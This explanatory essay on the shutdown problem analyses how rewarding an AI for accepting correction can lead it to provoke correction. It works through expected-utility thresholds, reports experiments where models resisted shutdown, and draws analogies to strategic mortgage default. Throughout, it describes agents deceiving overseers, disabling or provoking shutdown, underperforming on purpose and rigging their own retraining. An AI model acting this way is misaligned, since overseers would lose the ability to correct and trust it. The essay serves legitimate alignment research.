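# When rewarding acceptance of correction creates an incentive to need correction

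## Corrigibility and why anyone would reward it

A corrigible AI system tolerates or assists its developers' attempts to shut it down or change it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term. Most goals a developer could give a system work against corrigibility, because the system achieves nothing further once it is off. One remedy is to reward the system, in terms of whatever it pursues, for accepting correction. But a system that gains from correction may act in ways that make correction necessary.

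*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) describes an AI whose developers want it to produce cute images of animals. They give it the goal of shutting down, but they control the off switch. The AI starts producing disturbing images because those get it turned off. A variant with two payoffs makes the incentive easier to see. Suppose the agent receives 10 for finishing a batch of animal pictures and 12 for stopping after somebody presses its shutdown button, which in this literature means any signal that humans may send, after which the agent should stop. Nobody has a reason to press the button while the pictures are good, so the agent draws increasingly nasty ones until somebody does. The agent is working properly, since this behavior gets it the higher of the two payoffs its developers specified.

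### Agents, utility and reward

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it expects them to cause. Examples include a chess program and a language model that edits files and runs commands until it has finished a job. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. An agent can have a utility function without having feelings about the outcomes.

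Outcomes are rarely certain, so the standard theory has the agent maximise expected utility. For each action, one multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products; the agent takes the action with the largest sum. Soares and colleagues set this out for shutdown with a simple sequence. The agent takes a first action, $a_1$. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which ($o$). Then the agent takes a second action. The expected utility of the first action is

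$$E[U; a_1] = \sum_{o} p(o; a_1)\, U(a_1, o, A_2(a_1, o))$$

where $A_2(a_1, o)$ is the best second action once the agent has seen $o$. The term to watch is $p(o; a_1)$. The chance of a press depends on what the agent does first, so the agent can raise or lower it.

In the picture example, suppose good pictures have a 2% chance of leading to a press. Drawing them is worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 12 = 10.04. Disturbing pictures earn nothing in themselves but have a 90% chance of leading to a press. Drawing them is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the agent draws them instead.

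Reward in training is different, though people often confuse the two. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a score, which the training procedure uses to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system may end up pursuing something other than what its designers wanted the score to measure. Goldstein and Robinson recall a system whose designers wanted it to stack toy bricks and rewarded it for the height of one brick's underside. It learned to flip the brick over instead. They see the same risk with shutdown: a system rewarded for pressing a shutdown button might come to care about the button itself, in which case it would do best to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. Much of the formal work on corrigibility avoids this problem by assuming that the agent already has a known utility function.

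### Why almost any goal gives a reason to resist

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so this one has a reason to stop its builders from unplugging it, even though they assume they always can. It would also resist a change to its utility function that had it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. None of this requires a fear of death, as the picture-making agent also shows if its developers remove the 12 and a press leaves it with nothing. Making good pictures is then worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. If the agent can disconnect the button first and lose only 0.1 by doing so, it gets 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, so it disconnects the button.

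Understanding what its developers really wanted does not make an agent accept correction. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises one function, U, and learns that its programmers meant to give it another, U*. The agent judges the proposed change by U, and so counts it as a loss. It therefore has a reason to stop its programmers from making the change, or to let them believe that it was maximising U* all along. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, notes that one can describe shutdown as a change of goal, and a change of goal as shutdown followed by replacement with a different agent, so the two problems are nearly the same.

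Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Two such aims are staying in operation and keeping one's goals. Bostrom thinks keeping one's goals is more basic for software, which can copy itself or move between machines and so need not care about any particular body. He also allows exceptions, such as an agent that might change its own goals so that others could trust its promises.

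Researchers have put some of this into mathematical form. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues studied models in which an agent moves between states and collects reward in each. Such models often represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. Entering it rules out every other option, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that only a very particular reward function makes that the best move. Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the argument to the goals that are compatible with a system's training. The proof starts with a goal under which shutting down is best. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep revisiting gives a goal under which shutting down is no longer best. If there are n such states, there are n goals that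 avoid shutdown for each one that accepts it, so the share that avoid it is n/(n+1). Using this share as a forecast requires assuming that training is about equally likely to produce any of these goals. Turner and colleagues also caution that trained systems rarely behave optimally and that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

Philosophers have raised stronger objections to instrumental convergence. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, models an agent with randomly drawn desires and finds a bias towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later, but none towards survival as such. Part of the reason is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their aims, but most people sensibly do not spend their lives trying to get it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025),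 in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, and that one of them could be respect for human preferences, which could outweigh the usefulness of staying switched on.

These objections weaken the argument as a prediction about every powerful AI, but they apply much less to the chess robot. If an agent has one open-ended goal, would lose utility by being shut down, and can easily avoid shutdown, it will resist because resisting yields more utility. A developer who cannot rule out such a goal will want a way to counteract it.

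### How current models respond to shutdown requests

Experiments find that some existing models resist shutdown, depending on the model and its instructions. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose results Thorstad reports, gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over literally everything else reduced its resistance to 2%. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. When the instructions made clear that shutdown came first and how to comply, all three models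 complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda attribute the earlier resistance to models trying to finish their task, and do not claim that their wording would work everywhere. One reader replied that wanting to finish the task is exactly the reasoning described in the general argument, and that explicit instructions outweigh it for now. In October 2026, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more ordinary work. It inserted shutdown requests into recorded software tasks, 63,000 times across seven models, and gave the models a way to check that a request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests in the three settings. The highest single failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, and it rose to 47.5% when the model could not check the request. Some models continued after confirming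 that the request was genuine, giving reasons such as that the task came first or was nearly done.

All of this is evidence of models resisting correction, not seeking it. The tests didn't reward models for being shut down. In ShutdownMod, the experimenters also chose when to make each request, so a model that wanted to be stopped would have scored as compliant. Biyani and colleagues concede that an agent would also score as fully compliant if it talked its operator out of ever sending a request.

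### Paying for acceptance

Developers have everyday reasons to want their corrections to go through, and Hudson gives a few. They may have specified the wrong goal, as when training on user approval teaches a model to flatter. The system may have learned something other than the goal they specified. They may also change their minds about what they want.

Soares and colleagues thought that punishing resistance, the obvious way to secure acceptance, was a poor design. An agent that loses points for deceiving its programmers still gains by misleading them, so it has a reason to look for forms of influence that the written definition of deception misses. They compare such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Hudson shows the problem in a toy world of tiles, where an agent's route to a target crosses a tile that sometimes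 triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables these requests. Without a penalty, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If the developers penalise refusal, it first makes a detour to press the button. They could penalise the detour too, but in a realistic setting nobody can list every way of blocking a signal.

Compensating the agent looks better because the agent resists shutdown over what it would lose by stopping, and the developers make up that loss. Omohundro had noted that a system might accept a change of goals in return for payment if it were poor enough. Goldstein and Robinson want developers to reward shutdown outright, partly because it is much easier to define than human flourishing. They suggest defining it as computing use below some threshold and rewarding the agent in training each time it presses a shutdown button. They know that this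 invites manipulation. They think the disturbing pictures would show that the developers had built the agent's environment badly, and that the developers could adjust the design and try again because the failure ends in a shutdown.

In Hudson's toy world, an agent rewarded for accepting correction loops back over the trigger tile to set off correction requests that would not otherwise have come. If the reward is too small, the agent still resists correction, while too large a reward leads it to seek correction.

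Soares and colleagues had built both dangers into their statement of the problem. They write $U_N$ for the agent's normal goal, the one it pursues while nobody has ordered a correction, and they assume that $U_N$ may contain mistakes. They then look for a complete utility function that meets five requirements:

1. If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
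3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause a press in any other way.
4. The agent has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if those agents obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five requirements. Rewarding an agent for accepting shutdown puts the third at risk, which is that the agent must have no incentive to get the button pressed. A large enough reward meets the first two requirements, because the agent shuts down willingly and has no wish to keep anyone away from the button, but it also makes the agent want the button pressed. The problem is worst when the agent cannot reach the button itself. People press a shutdown button when a system behaves badly, so an agent that wants them to press it has to behave badly. Soares and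 colleagues warn that such an agent might do deliberate harm to convince its programmers to shut it down.

Thorstad drops the third requirement, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. That reason does not apply to the picture-making agent, which had no fault to report before it started drawing disturbing pictures.

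## Three conditions a reward for acceptance must meet

A reward of 12 for stopping led the picture-making agent to provoke a press of the button, and a reward of zero led it to disconnect the button. A reward in between might avoid both problems. Soares and colleagues worked out when such a reward exists, using the three-step model introduced earlier: a first action, a press or no press, and a second action, which may be to shut down.

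If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility comes from its normal goal, $U_N$. After a press, the agent gets $c_{high}$ for shutting down and a smaller amount, $c_{low}$, for doing anything else. The reward for acceptance, $c_{high}$, must meet the first three requirements in the list above. Under the compliance condition, shutting down after a press must be worth more to the agent than resisting. Before any press, the agent must not gain by preventing one (the no-prevention condition) or by causing one (the no-inducement condition).

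Compliance is the easiest condition to meet. The press has already happened when the agent takes its second action, so the agent only has to compare $c_{high}$, its payoff for shutting down, with $c_{low}$, its payoff for resisting. It shuts down whether these payoffs are 10 and 0 or 1,010 and 1,000. Before the press, however, the two pairs have opposite effects. An agent that expects 100 from carrying on would lose 90 from a press under the first pair, which gives it a reason to prevent the press, and gain 910 under the second, which gives it a reason to cause one. Compliance therefore depends only on the difference between the payoffs for accepting and resisting, while prevention and inducement depend on how the reward compares with the payoff for carrying on. Adding a constant to a utility function normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here the extra 1,000 is added only to the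 payoffs that follow a press.

An example from Thorstad helps separate the two stages. On a walk, Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it than not, but when told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. The dog has complied, but that doesn't settle how it will behave on the next walk. If the owner gives it a biscuit for every item it drops, and it likes biscuits more than what it finds on the pavement, it has a reason to pick up more.

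Thorstad instead uses the dog to argue that a request can itself change what an agent prefers. An agent that cares about human wishes will mind defying a request, and it may also take the request as evidence that carrying on would end badly. Both considerations make resisting less attractive, but they have much less effect on an agent that acts before anyone has asked it for anything.

### Deriving the two thresholds

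Let $V$ be what the agent expects from its normal goal if it behaves ordinarily and nobody presses the button, and let $p$ be the probability of a press when it behaves ordinarily. Ordinary behaviour is then worth

$$E[\text{ordinary}] = (1-p)\,V + p\,c_{high}$$

Now suppose the agent can make a press less likely, for instance by deceiving the programmers or blocking their way to the button. This lowers the probability of a press by $d$, and it costs the agent an amount $\chi$ in terms of its normal goal. The agent bears that cost only if the button stays unpressed, because after a press its normal goal no longer counts. Preventing a press is therefore worth

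$$E[\text{prevent}] = (1-p+d)(V-\chi) + (p-d)\,c_{high}$$

Subtracting the value of ordinary behaviour leaves

$$d\,(V - c_{high}) - (1-p+d)\,\chi$$

The first term is the gain. With probability $d$, the agent gets $V$ where it would otherwise have got $c_{high}$. The second term is the cost of the manipulation multiplied by the chance that the agent ends up paying it. The total is positive, and so the agent prevents the press, when

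$$c_{high} < V - \frac{(1-p+d)\,\chi}{d}$$

This is Theorem 1 of Soares and colleagues, with the terms slightly rearranged. For any manipulation of this kind, there is a level of reward below which the agent will choose the manipulation over ordinary behavior.

Theorem 2 covers manipulation that makes a press more likely. If it raises the probability by $r$ at the same cost, then

$$E[\text{cause}] = (1-p-r)(V-\chi) + (p+r)\,c_{high}$$

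and its advantage over ordinary behaviour is

$$r\,(c_{high} - V) - (1-p-r)\,\chi$$

so the agent causes a press when

$$c_{high} > V + \frac{(1-p-r)\,\chi}{r}$$

Neither theorem defines manipulation. An agent might take extra trouble to make sure that a program it has written will obey shutdown commands, and the programmers might then be less inclined to press the button. This takes effort and lowers the chance of a press, but nobody would object to it. Soares and colleagues also note that some manipulation does not fit this pattern. The theorems show only that if the agent can influence the press at some loss to itself, a badly chosen reward will make it worth doing so.

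### A worked example

Suppose carrying on is worth 100, the probability of a press is 0.1, and manipulation costs 2 if the button stays unpressed. If the agent can cut the probability of a press to 0, it will do so whenever the reward is below

$$100 - \frac{1 \times 2}{0.1} = 80$$

With a reward of 70, for example, ordinary behaviour is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = 97, and preventing the press is worth 98. If the agent can instead raise the probability to 0.9, it will do so whenever the reward is above

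$$100 + \frac{0.1 \times 2}{0.8} = 100.25$$

With a reward of 101, ordinary behaviour is worth 100.1 and causing a press is worth 0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 101 = 100.7, so the agent does better by causing one. A reward between 80 and 100.25 gives the agent no reason to resist a press or cause one. The table applies these thresholds to four pairs of payoffs.

| Payoff for accepting | Payoff for resisting | Before a press, the agent | After a press, the agent |
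|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | prevents it | shuts down |
| 90 | 80 | leaves the button alone | shuts down |
| 110 | 100 | causes it | shuts down |
| 90 | 95 | leaves the button alone | resists |

In each of the first three rows, the rewards for accepting and resisting differ by 10 and the agent complies, but only the rewards in the second row keep it from interfering with the button. In the last row, the agent does not interfere with the button because it intends to ignore it.

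The safe range extends 20 below the value of carrying on but only 0.25 above it, for two reasons. First, a press is unlikely to begin with, so the agent can lower its probability by at most 0.1 but can raise it by 0.8, which is eight times as much. Second, the agent bears the cost of 2 only if the button stays unpressed. That is certain after it successfully prevents a press, but happens only one time in ten after it tries to cause one. Multiplying these factors of eight and ten gives the eightyfold difference between the margins.

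The second of these effects depends on the modelling assumption that a press wipes out the cost. If the agent paid 2 either way, the upper threshold would be 102.5. That is still much closer to 100 than the lower threshold is, and the difference grows as presses become rarer. At a press probability of 1%, the agent would spend 2 on prevention only if the reward were below −100, while the upper threshold would stay close to 100. Because the margin is wider below 100, a developer who had to guess at the reward would do better to guess low.

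The reward for acceptance could exceed the value of carrying on by a wider margin for the picture-making agent, because drawing disturbing pictures meant giving up the whole 10 if nobody pressed the button. The formulas give a safe range of 5 to about 11.14 for this agent, so a reward of 8 would have kept it drawing good pictures and leaving the button alone.

These margins exist only because the agent loses some utility when it manipulates. If that loss falls from 2 to 0.1 in the main example, the safe range shrinks to between 99 and 100.0125, and if there is no loss, only a reward of exactly 100 is safe. Soares and colleagues make this point in a footnote, and it matters more for capable agents, which can presumably find ways to influence people at a smaller loss. If an agent has several ways of influencing the press, the most effective one with the smallest loss limits how safe the agent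 is.

Setting the reward equal to the value of carrying on works in the three-step model, but designers would need to know that value. According to *Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of AI alignment, designers cannot foresee the best plans an AI will find, so they cannot set the two payoffs equal in advance. The value also changes while the agent is running. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts with equal payoffs and then wins the lottery, which gives it more to lose from a press. In the worked example, with the reward fixed at 100, the agent would prevent a press if carrying on became worth more than 120. It would cause a press if that value fell below 99.75, which could happen after a minor setback in its work. The utility indifference method tries to solve this by adjusting the payoff as the agent's expectations change.

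### When interfering with the button pays for itself

So far, the agent has always lost something by manipulating. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when it loses nothing. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system tries to learn what a human values from what the human does. In Carey's version, there is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error in the system's reward function. The human can order a shutdown only if the system passes through a state Carey calls the button state. Shutdown benefits the human only by preventing the damage a faulty system would do.

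Carey first gives the system a large reward for shutting down. The system then shuts down even when its reward function is correct, so the human never gets useful work from it. Carey next sets the reward equal to what the system would expect to get by continuing from the button state. The outcome then depends on whether avoiding the button state slightly lowers or raises the system's reward. If it lowers the reward, the system passes through the button state, where the human can stop it, and the human's expected payoff is 0.9. If it raises the reward, the system goes around the button state, and the human can expect a loss whatever orders they give. Carey considers a small increase as realistic as a small decrease, since the system might find another use for the button's hardware or computing resources.

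In the worked example, such a gain can leave no safe reward. Suppose preventing a press now earns the agent 1 instead of costing it 2, while causing a press still costs 2. Prevention is then worth 101, and the agent will prevent the press unless the reward is at least 110. But any reward above 100.25 makes it worth causing a press. A reward large enough to stop the agent from disabling the button therefore also gives it a reason to get the button pressed.

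*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) has a similar result for an agent that makes cars. The agent's payoff includes a term that balances what it gets with and without a button press. The simulations vary how many cars the agent makes as a side effect of pressing or disabling the button. The agent leaves the button alone when interfering means fewer cars, but interferes when it means more, because the balancing term doesn't remove incentives already present in the normal goal. The paper is more optimistic than Carey about how often this will happen, because an agent will usually have better uses for its resources than tampering with a button. Even so, it concludes that designers must ensure interfering leaves the agent worse off.

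### Steering the correction without a bonus

Shutdown normally becomes attractive to an agent only with a reward, but other corrections leave the agent running, and some may help it pursue the goal it already has. Suppose the developers of the picture-making agent respond to slow work by giving it more computing power, which raises the value it expects from its normal goal from 100 to 130. Even without a reward for accepting the change, 130 is well above the 100.25 at which causing a correction became worthwhile in the worked example. If the costs and probabilities are similar, the agent therefore has a reason to work slowly until somebody notices.

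*Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, by Alex Turner (TurnTrout), makes the general argument. VNM refers to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for an agent to count as maximising expected utility. The agent in Turner's model moves between three states, A, B and C, and after ten steps collects a reward that depends on where it finishes. At the start it can disable correction and then go wherever it likes. If it does not, humans replace its plan with one that leads to A. An agent that ranks A highest has no reason to object, but it hardly needed correction, since it would have gone to A anyway. An agent that ranks B or C highest will disable correction.

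TurnTrout then considers rewarding the agent for ending up corrected, so that it ranks every corrected outcome above every uncorrected one. The agent accepts whatever correction the humans have in mind. But if they weren't planning to correct it and it can persuade them to, it will. This is the same result as Theorem 2, reached without numbers.

So far, the humans make the same correction whatever the agent does. In practice they would choose a correction based on how the system was behaving, which gives the agent some control over the choice. If one kind of fault leads them to send it to A and another leads them to send it to B, an agent that prefers B can display the second kind. TurnTrout concludes that with enough variety in the available corrections, an agent can get humans to correct it in just the way that serves its original objective.

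*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) described something close to this several years earlier. In its main example, an agent is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which to value, though it already expects them to say cake. If it asks, it will value only cakes and will bake one, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it can cause three deaths at half value, for a utility of 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If the numbers are reversed, so that it can bake three cakes or cause one death, it becomes eager to ask, because hearing the expected answer raises its utility from 1.5 to 3. The agent gets no reward for asking or for staying silent. Whether it seeks or avoids correction depends on which values would be easier to satisfy.

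Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) defined this property formally in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They call a learning process riggable if the agent's own behaviour can shift, on average, which goal it ends up with. Their example is a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. The child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, so the child asks the mother. Even with a penalty of 1 for asking her, the child would still do so, because 9 is more than 1.

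The same paper includes a small experiment in which a learning agent plays the child on a grid. The money that a banker wants is next to the starting square. When only the mother would say banker, the agent learned to walk to her, hear the answer it already expected, and walk back for the money, scoring 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 under the banker goal, but the agent could not count that goal as settled until it asked. When both parents would say doctor, the agent learned never to ask either, and took the money while its goal was still officially undecided. The agent sought correction in the first case and avoided it in the second, although the setup contained no reward for accepting correction.

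How much of this carries over to real systems depends on how widely the available corrections vary, which TurnTrout calls a key parameter. If humans would make the same change whatever they saw, the agent can only allow the change or block it. When the possible corrections vary more, some of them will suit the agent, so it has less reason to block correction and more reason to steer it. Retraining in response to observed faults allows far more variety than a button that only switches the system off, which allows almost none. Armstrong and colleagues believe that any learning process humans can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. A process counts as riggable even if the agent can shift it only slightly, so this claim is weaker than it may sound.

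TurnTrout has since become critical of the whole approach. A note added in May 2023 describes the post as correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because it treats the reward used in training as the system's goal and assumes that the system behaves optimally. The thresholds of Soares and colleagues also assume an optimal agent. They describe the incentives that a set of payoffs creates, but a trained model might not respond to those incentives.

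To steer its own correction deliberately, a model would at least have to consider how its present behaviour affects the way its developers change it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report examples of the language model GLM-5.3 doing this, which they found in records of routine tests at the safety organisation Apollo Research. The tests did not mention training, but the model occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely in later models. In these examples, it seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted it to have. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to keep goals its developers did not want.

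## Failing in order to qualify: what assistance programmes show

An agent that always takes its best option will bring about its own correction whenever that leaves it better off. Real agents are less consistent, and most of the evidence on how they respond to such incentives comes from people. Governments and companies often reserve help for those who have already failed, such as borrowers who have fallen behind on a loan or towns that have run short of money. A qualifying failure is one that somebody must suffer or show to receive help. It plays the same role in an assistance programme as a pressed button does in the theory of shutdown. Economists have measured how often homeowners, schools and local governments fail because of the help that follows.

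### Less care, expected rescue and deliberate failure

Help for those who fail can cause more failures without anyone failing on purpose. Moral hazard occurs when people take less care, or more risks, because someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose a shop is worth 100 to its owner in a normal year and 40 after a fire, and that spending 3 on sprinklers cuts the chance of a fire by ten percentage points. The sprinklers save the owner 0.1 × 60 = 6 on average, so the owner buys them. Now suppose insurance pays the owner 45 after a fire, leaving the owner with 85. The sprinklers then save the owner only 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, which is less than they cost, so the owner doesn't buy them. Fires become more likely, but the owner still loses 15 in a fire and has no reason to start one.

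If the policy instead pays enough to make the burnt shop worth 110, the owner gains 10 from a fire and has a reason to start one. Only this policy breaks the no-inducement condition. Any help that makes failure less painful creates moral hazard, but people have a reason to fail deliberately only when the help makes failing better than carrying on.

In a 1975 essay, the economist James Buchanan described the Samaritan's dilemma, faced by a helper who cannot bring himself to refuse somebody in need, even when that person responds to the help by doing less. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* ranks the four outcomes of Buchanan's game for each player from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The helper's ranking comes first in each cell.

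| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Helper gives | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Helper refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The helper does better by giving whatever the recipient does, getting 4 rather than 2 if the recipient works and 3 rather than 1 if not. The recipient can see this and works less, to get 4 rather than 3. They end up in the top right cell, which the helper likes less than the top left. The helper could fix this with a believable threat to give only to a recipient who works, because the recipient would then get 3 by working and 1 by not working. But if the recipient still didn't work, the helper would get 3 by giving and 1 by refusing, and so would give.

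Buchanan also described a passive version, in which the recipient acts so as to prompt help that the helper would not otherwise offer. Suppose the helper ranks keeping the money while the recipient works at 4, giving it to a recipient who works at 3, giving it to one who has stopped at 2, and refusing one who has stopped at 1. The recipient's ranking is the same as before. The recipient gets 2 by working, because the helper then keeps the money, and 4 by stopping, because the helper then gives it. A recipient who moves first will therefore stop working, which leaves the helper with 2 instead of 4. Sescon compares the helper's position to that of someone facing a ransom demand.

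The developers of the picture-making agent are in the same position, since the agent moves first and they press the button only in response. Buchanan's remedy was for helpers to become firm enough to stop helping. According to an article on the essay in ProMarket, an economics publication, he expected recipients to go back to work once the help stopped. But the helper would first have to watch them go hungry, and Buchanan thought most people had grown too "soft" for that. Firmness doesn't help the developers, who built the button to stop a system that misbehaves. If they refuse to press it, the agent keeps making disturbing pictures. Their remaining option is to change what the agent gains from a press.

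Sescon writes that helpers commonly make refusal believable by announcing rules in advance that cut off help to anyone who breaks its conditions, or by handing the decision to someone instructed to follow those rules. Sescon also argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's own effort. A farm household that works four hours a day and still goes short of food will keep working four hours if it receives just enough food to cover the gap. If it receives more, it may cut back to two. If it has spare land and receives a tractor and some training, it may work eight. In data on Philippine households, Sescon finds that gifts and remittances generally replaced work but were associated with longer hours among people who already worked hard.

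That is a fair limit on Buchanan's argument, but it applies to gifts that do not depend on failure. If an agency gave tractors only to farms that had failed, a farmer who wanted one would have a reason to fail first, even if he planned to work hard afterwards. An agent that works slowly to get more computing power has the same incentive.

### Real failures, new labels and neglect

People can produce a qualifying failure in different ways. A homeowner who could pay the mortgage may stop paying, so the missed payments are real. A school may classify more of its pupils as disabled even though the pupils have not changed. A town council may let its debts grow, without planning a crisis, because it expects the government to step in.

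An AI system could also spoil its own work, report a fault it does not have, or notice a fault and leave it alone. An inspector who checks whether the fault exists will catch the false report. Spoiled work will pass that check because the fault is real, so the inspector would also have to find out whether the system could have avoided it. Neglect is even harder to prove, because a system that ignored a fault may look just like one that never noticed it.

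### Countrywide's borrowers

The best evidence of deliberate failure comes from the American mortgage crisis. In June 2008, the attorneys general of California and Illinois sued Countrywide, a large mortgage company, for deceptive lending, and officials in more than thirty other states followed. Countrywide settled on 6 October and agreed to offer easier terms on the subprime first mortgages it serviced nationwide. Subprime loans go mostly to people with weak credit records. Borrowers would generally qualify once they were sixty days behind on payments, and Countrywide would start contacting them in December.

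Many of these borrowers had loans with a low interest rate for the first two years and usually a higher one after that. If they had kept up their payments until the rate changed and then fell sixty days behind, Countrywide had to restore the original rate for five years without asking for proof of income. It also had to consider other borrowers with such loans who were seriously behind, no matter when they had fallen behind, and could cut their rates to as little as 3.5%. The average Countrywide loan of this type was about $196,000, then at 8.6%, so a cut to 3.5% would have saved roughly $10,000 a year in interest.

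A borrower who was up to date could meet the sixty-day rule by missing two payments in a row. Some people wrote on internet forums that they had done so, and some said the company had told them they would not qualify otherwise. Countrywide had foreseen the danger, and the settlement let it impose stricter checks if it found that many borrowers were missing payments on purpose, but newspapers seem to have given that clause little attention.

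Mayer, Morrison and colleagues (2014), in *Mortgage Modification and Strategic Behavior*, used the announcement to measure how many borrowers responded this way. They found that Countrywide's monthly delinquency rate rose by 0.54 percentage points, or about 10%. Their earlier draft (2011), which put the increase at 13%, describes the method in detail. It compares Countrywide's borrowers with people who had the same type of loan from other companies, excluding three that started similar programmes at about the same time. In September 2008 the two groups had almost identical credit scores, and their average interest rates differed by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

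For each month, the researchers calculated the share of borrowers up to date two months earlier who had since gone straight to sixty days behind. They then compared how much this rate changed in the two groups between the summer and the last three months of 2008. Defaults were rising everywhere as the economy worsened, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted the recession's effect as part of the settlement's. The method assumes that the rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the settlement.

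A rise in defaults does not show that anyone defaulted on purpose. Some borrowers may have been close to default already and simply stopped paying a month or two early. The researchers therefore looked at people who had the least reason to default, either because they had plenty of unused credit on their cards or because their homes were still worth more than they owed. The draft gives these results:

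| Borrowers | Monthly rate before the settlement | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused card credit worth 5 or more mortgage payments | 3.0% | 0.62 | 21% |
| Unused card credit worth 2 to 4 payments | 3.9% | 0.48 | 12% |
| Unused card credit worth 0 or 1 payment | 5.5% | 0.66 | 12% |
| Mortgage debt below the value of the home | 3.1% | 0.47 | 15% |
| Mortgage debt 100% to 120% of the value | 3.9% | 0.66 | 17% |
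| Mortgage debt above 120% of the value | 7.8% | 0.83 | 11% |

The published paper reports that defaults rose most among the borrowers least likely to default otherwise. In the draft, borrowers with the most card credit had the largest relative increase, but their increase in percentage points was about the same as that of borrowers with almost no card credit. Borrowers who owed far more than their homes were worth had the largest percentage-point increase. The finding still matters, because people who could have charged five months of mortgage payments to their cards were not being forced into default.

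The borrowers' handling of their other debts also suggests that they defaulted to qualify for help. The settlement covered only first mortgages, so a family that had run out of money should also have fallen behind on its credit cards and any second mortgage. Mayer and colleagues found no effect on card delinquency, and delinquency on second mortgages rose by only 0.025 percentage points on a base of 5.6%. Meanwhile, the chance that a borrower defaulted on the first mortgage while keeping up a second one rose by 57%. It is odd to keep paying the second mortgage instead of the first, which has the stronger legal claim on the house, but it makes sense if only defaulting on the first brings help.

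The researchers also checked fixed-rate loans. Countrywide had to help only subprime borrowers, and in the draft a fixed-rate loan counts as subprime if the borrower's credit score was below 620 when the loan began. Defaults on these loans rose by about 30% from a base of 1.5% a month. Defaults did not rise among Countrywide's other fixed-rate borrowers, who could not qualify. Bad publicity or poor service should have affected both groups.

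The evidence has weak points. Delinquency among Countrywide's borrowers had already risen by 0.25 percentage points relative to the comparison group between the spring and summer of 2008, before the settlement was announced. Part of the later increase could be a continuation of that trend, although borrowers with ample card credit showed almost no earlier change and still responded strongly. The effect also faded quickly. By January and February 2009, the draft finds no statistically significant difference from the summer gap. Perhaps the borrowers who were willing to default had already done so. Other companies' borrowers may also have begun to miss payments in the hope of help from the federal plan announced in February.

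### Staying behind, and the federal programme

In *Strategic Default Induced by Loan Modification Programs*, Li and Zhao (2016) give a much larger figure for the same settlement. They estimate that by January 2009 it had added about nine percentage points of deliberate default to a base rate of 30%.

The two estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. Mayer and colleagues report a monthly rate, and three months at 0.54 points add up to about 1.6 points. They also exclude borrowers who were already behind when the settlement was announced. Li and Zhao include these borrowers, who could stay eligible by not catching up. According to a trade-press article, *Report Says Loan Modification Programs Trigger Strategic Default*, a version of Li and Zhao's work found that about a third of the loans were already past due and that their borrowers made up roughly half of the deliberate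 defaulters.

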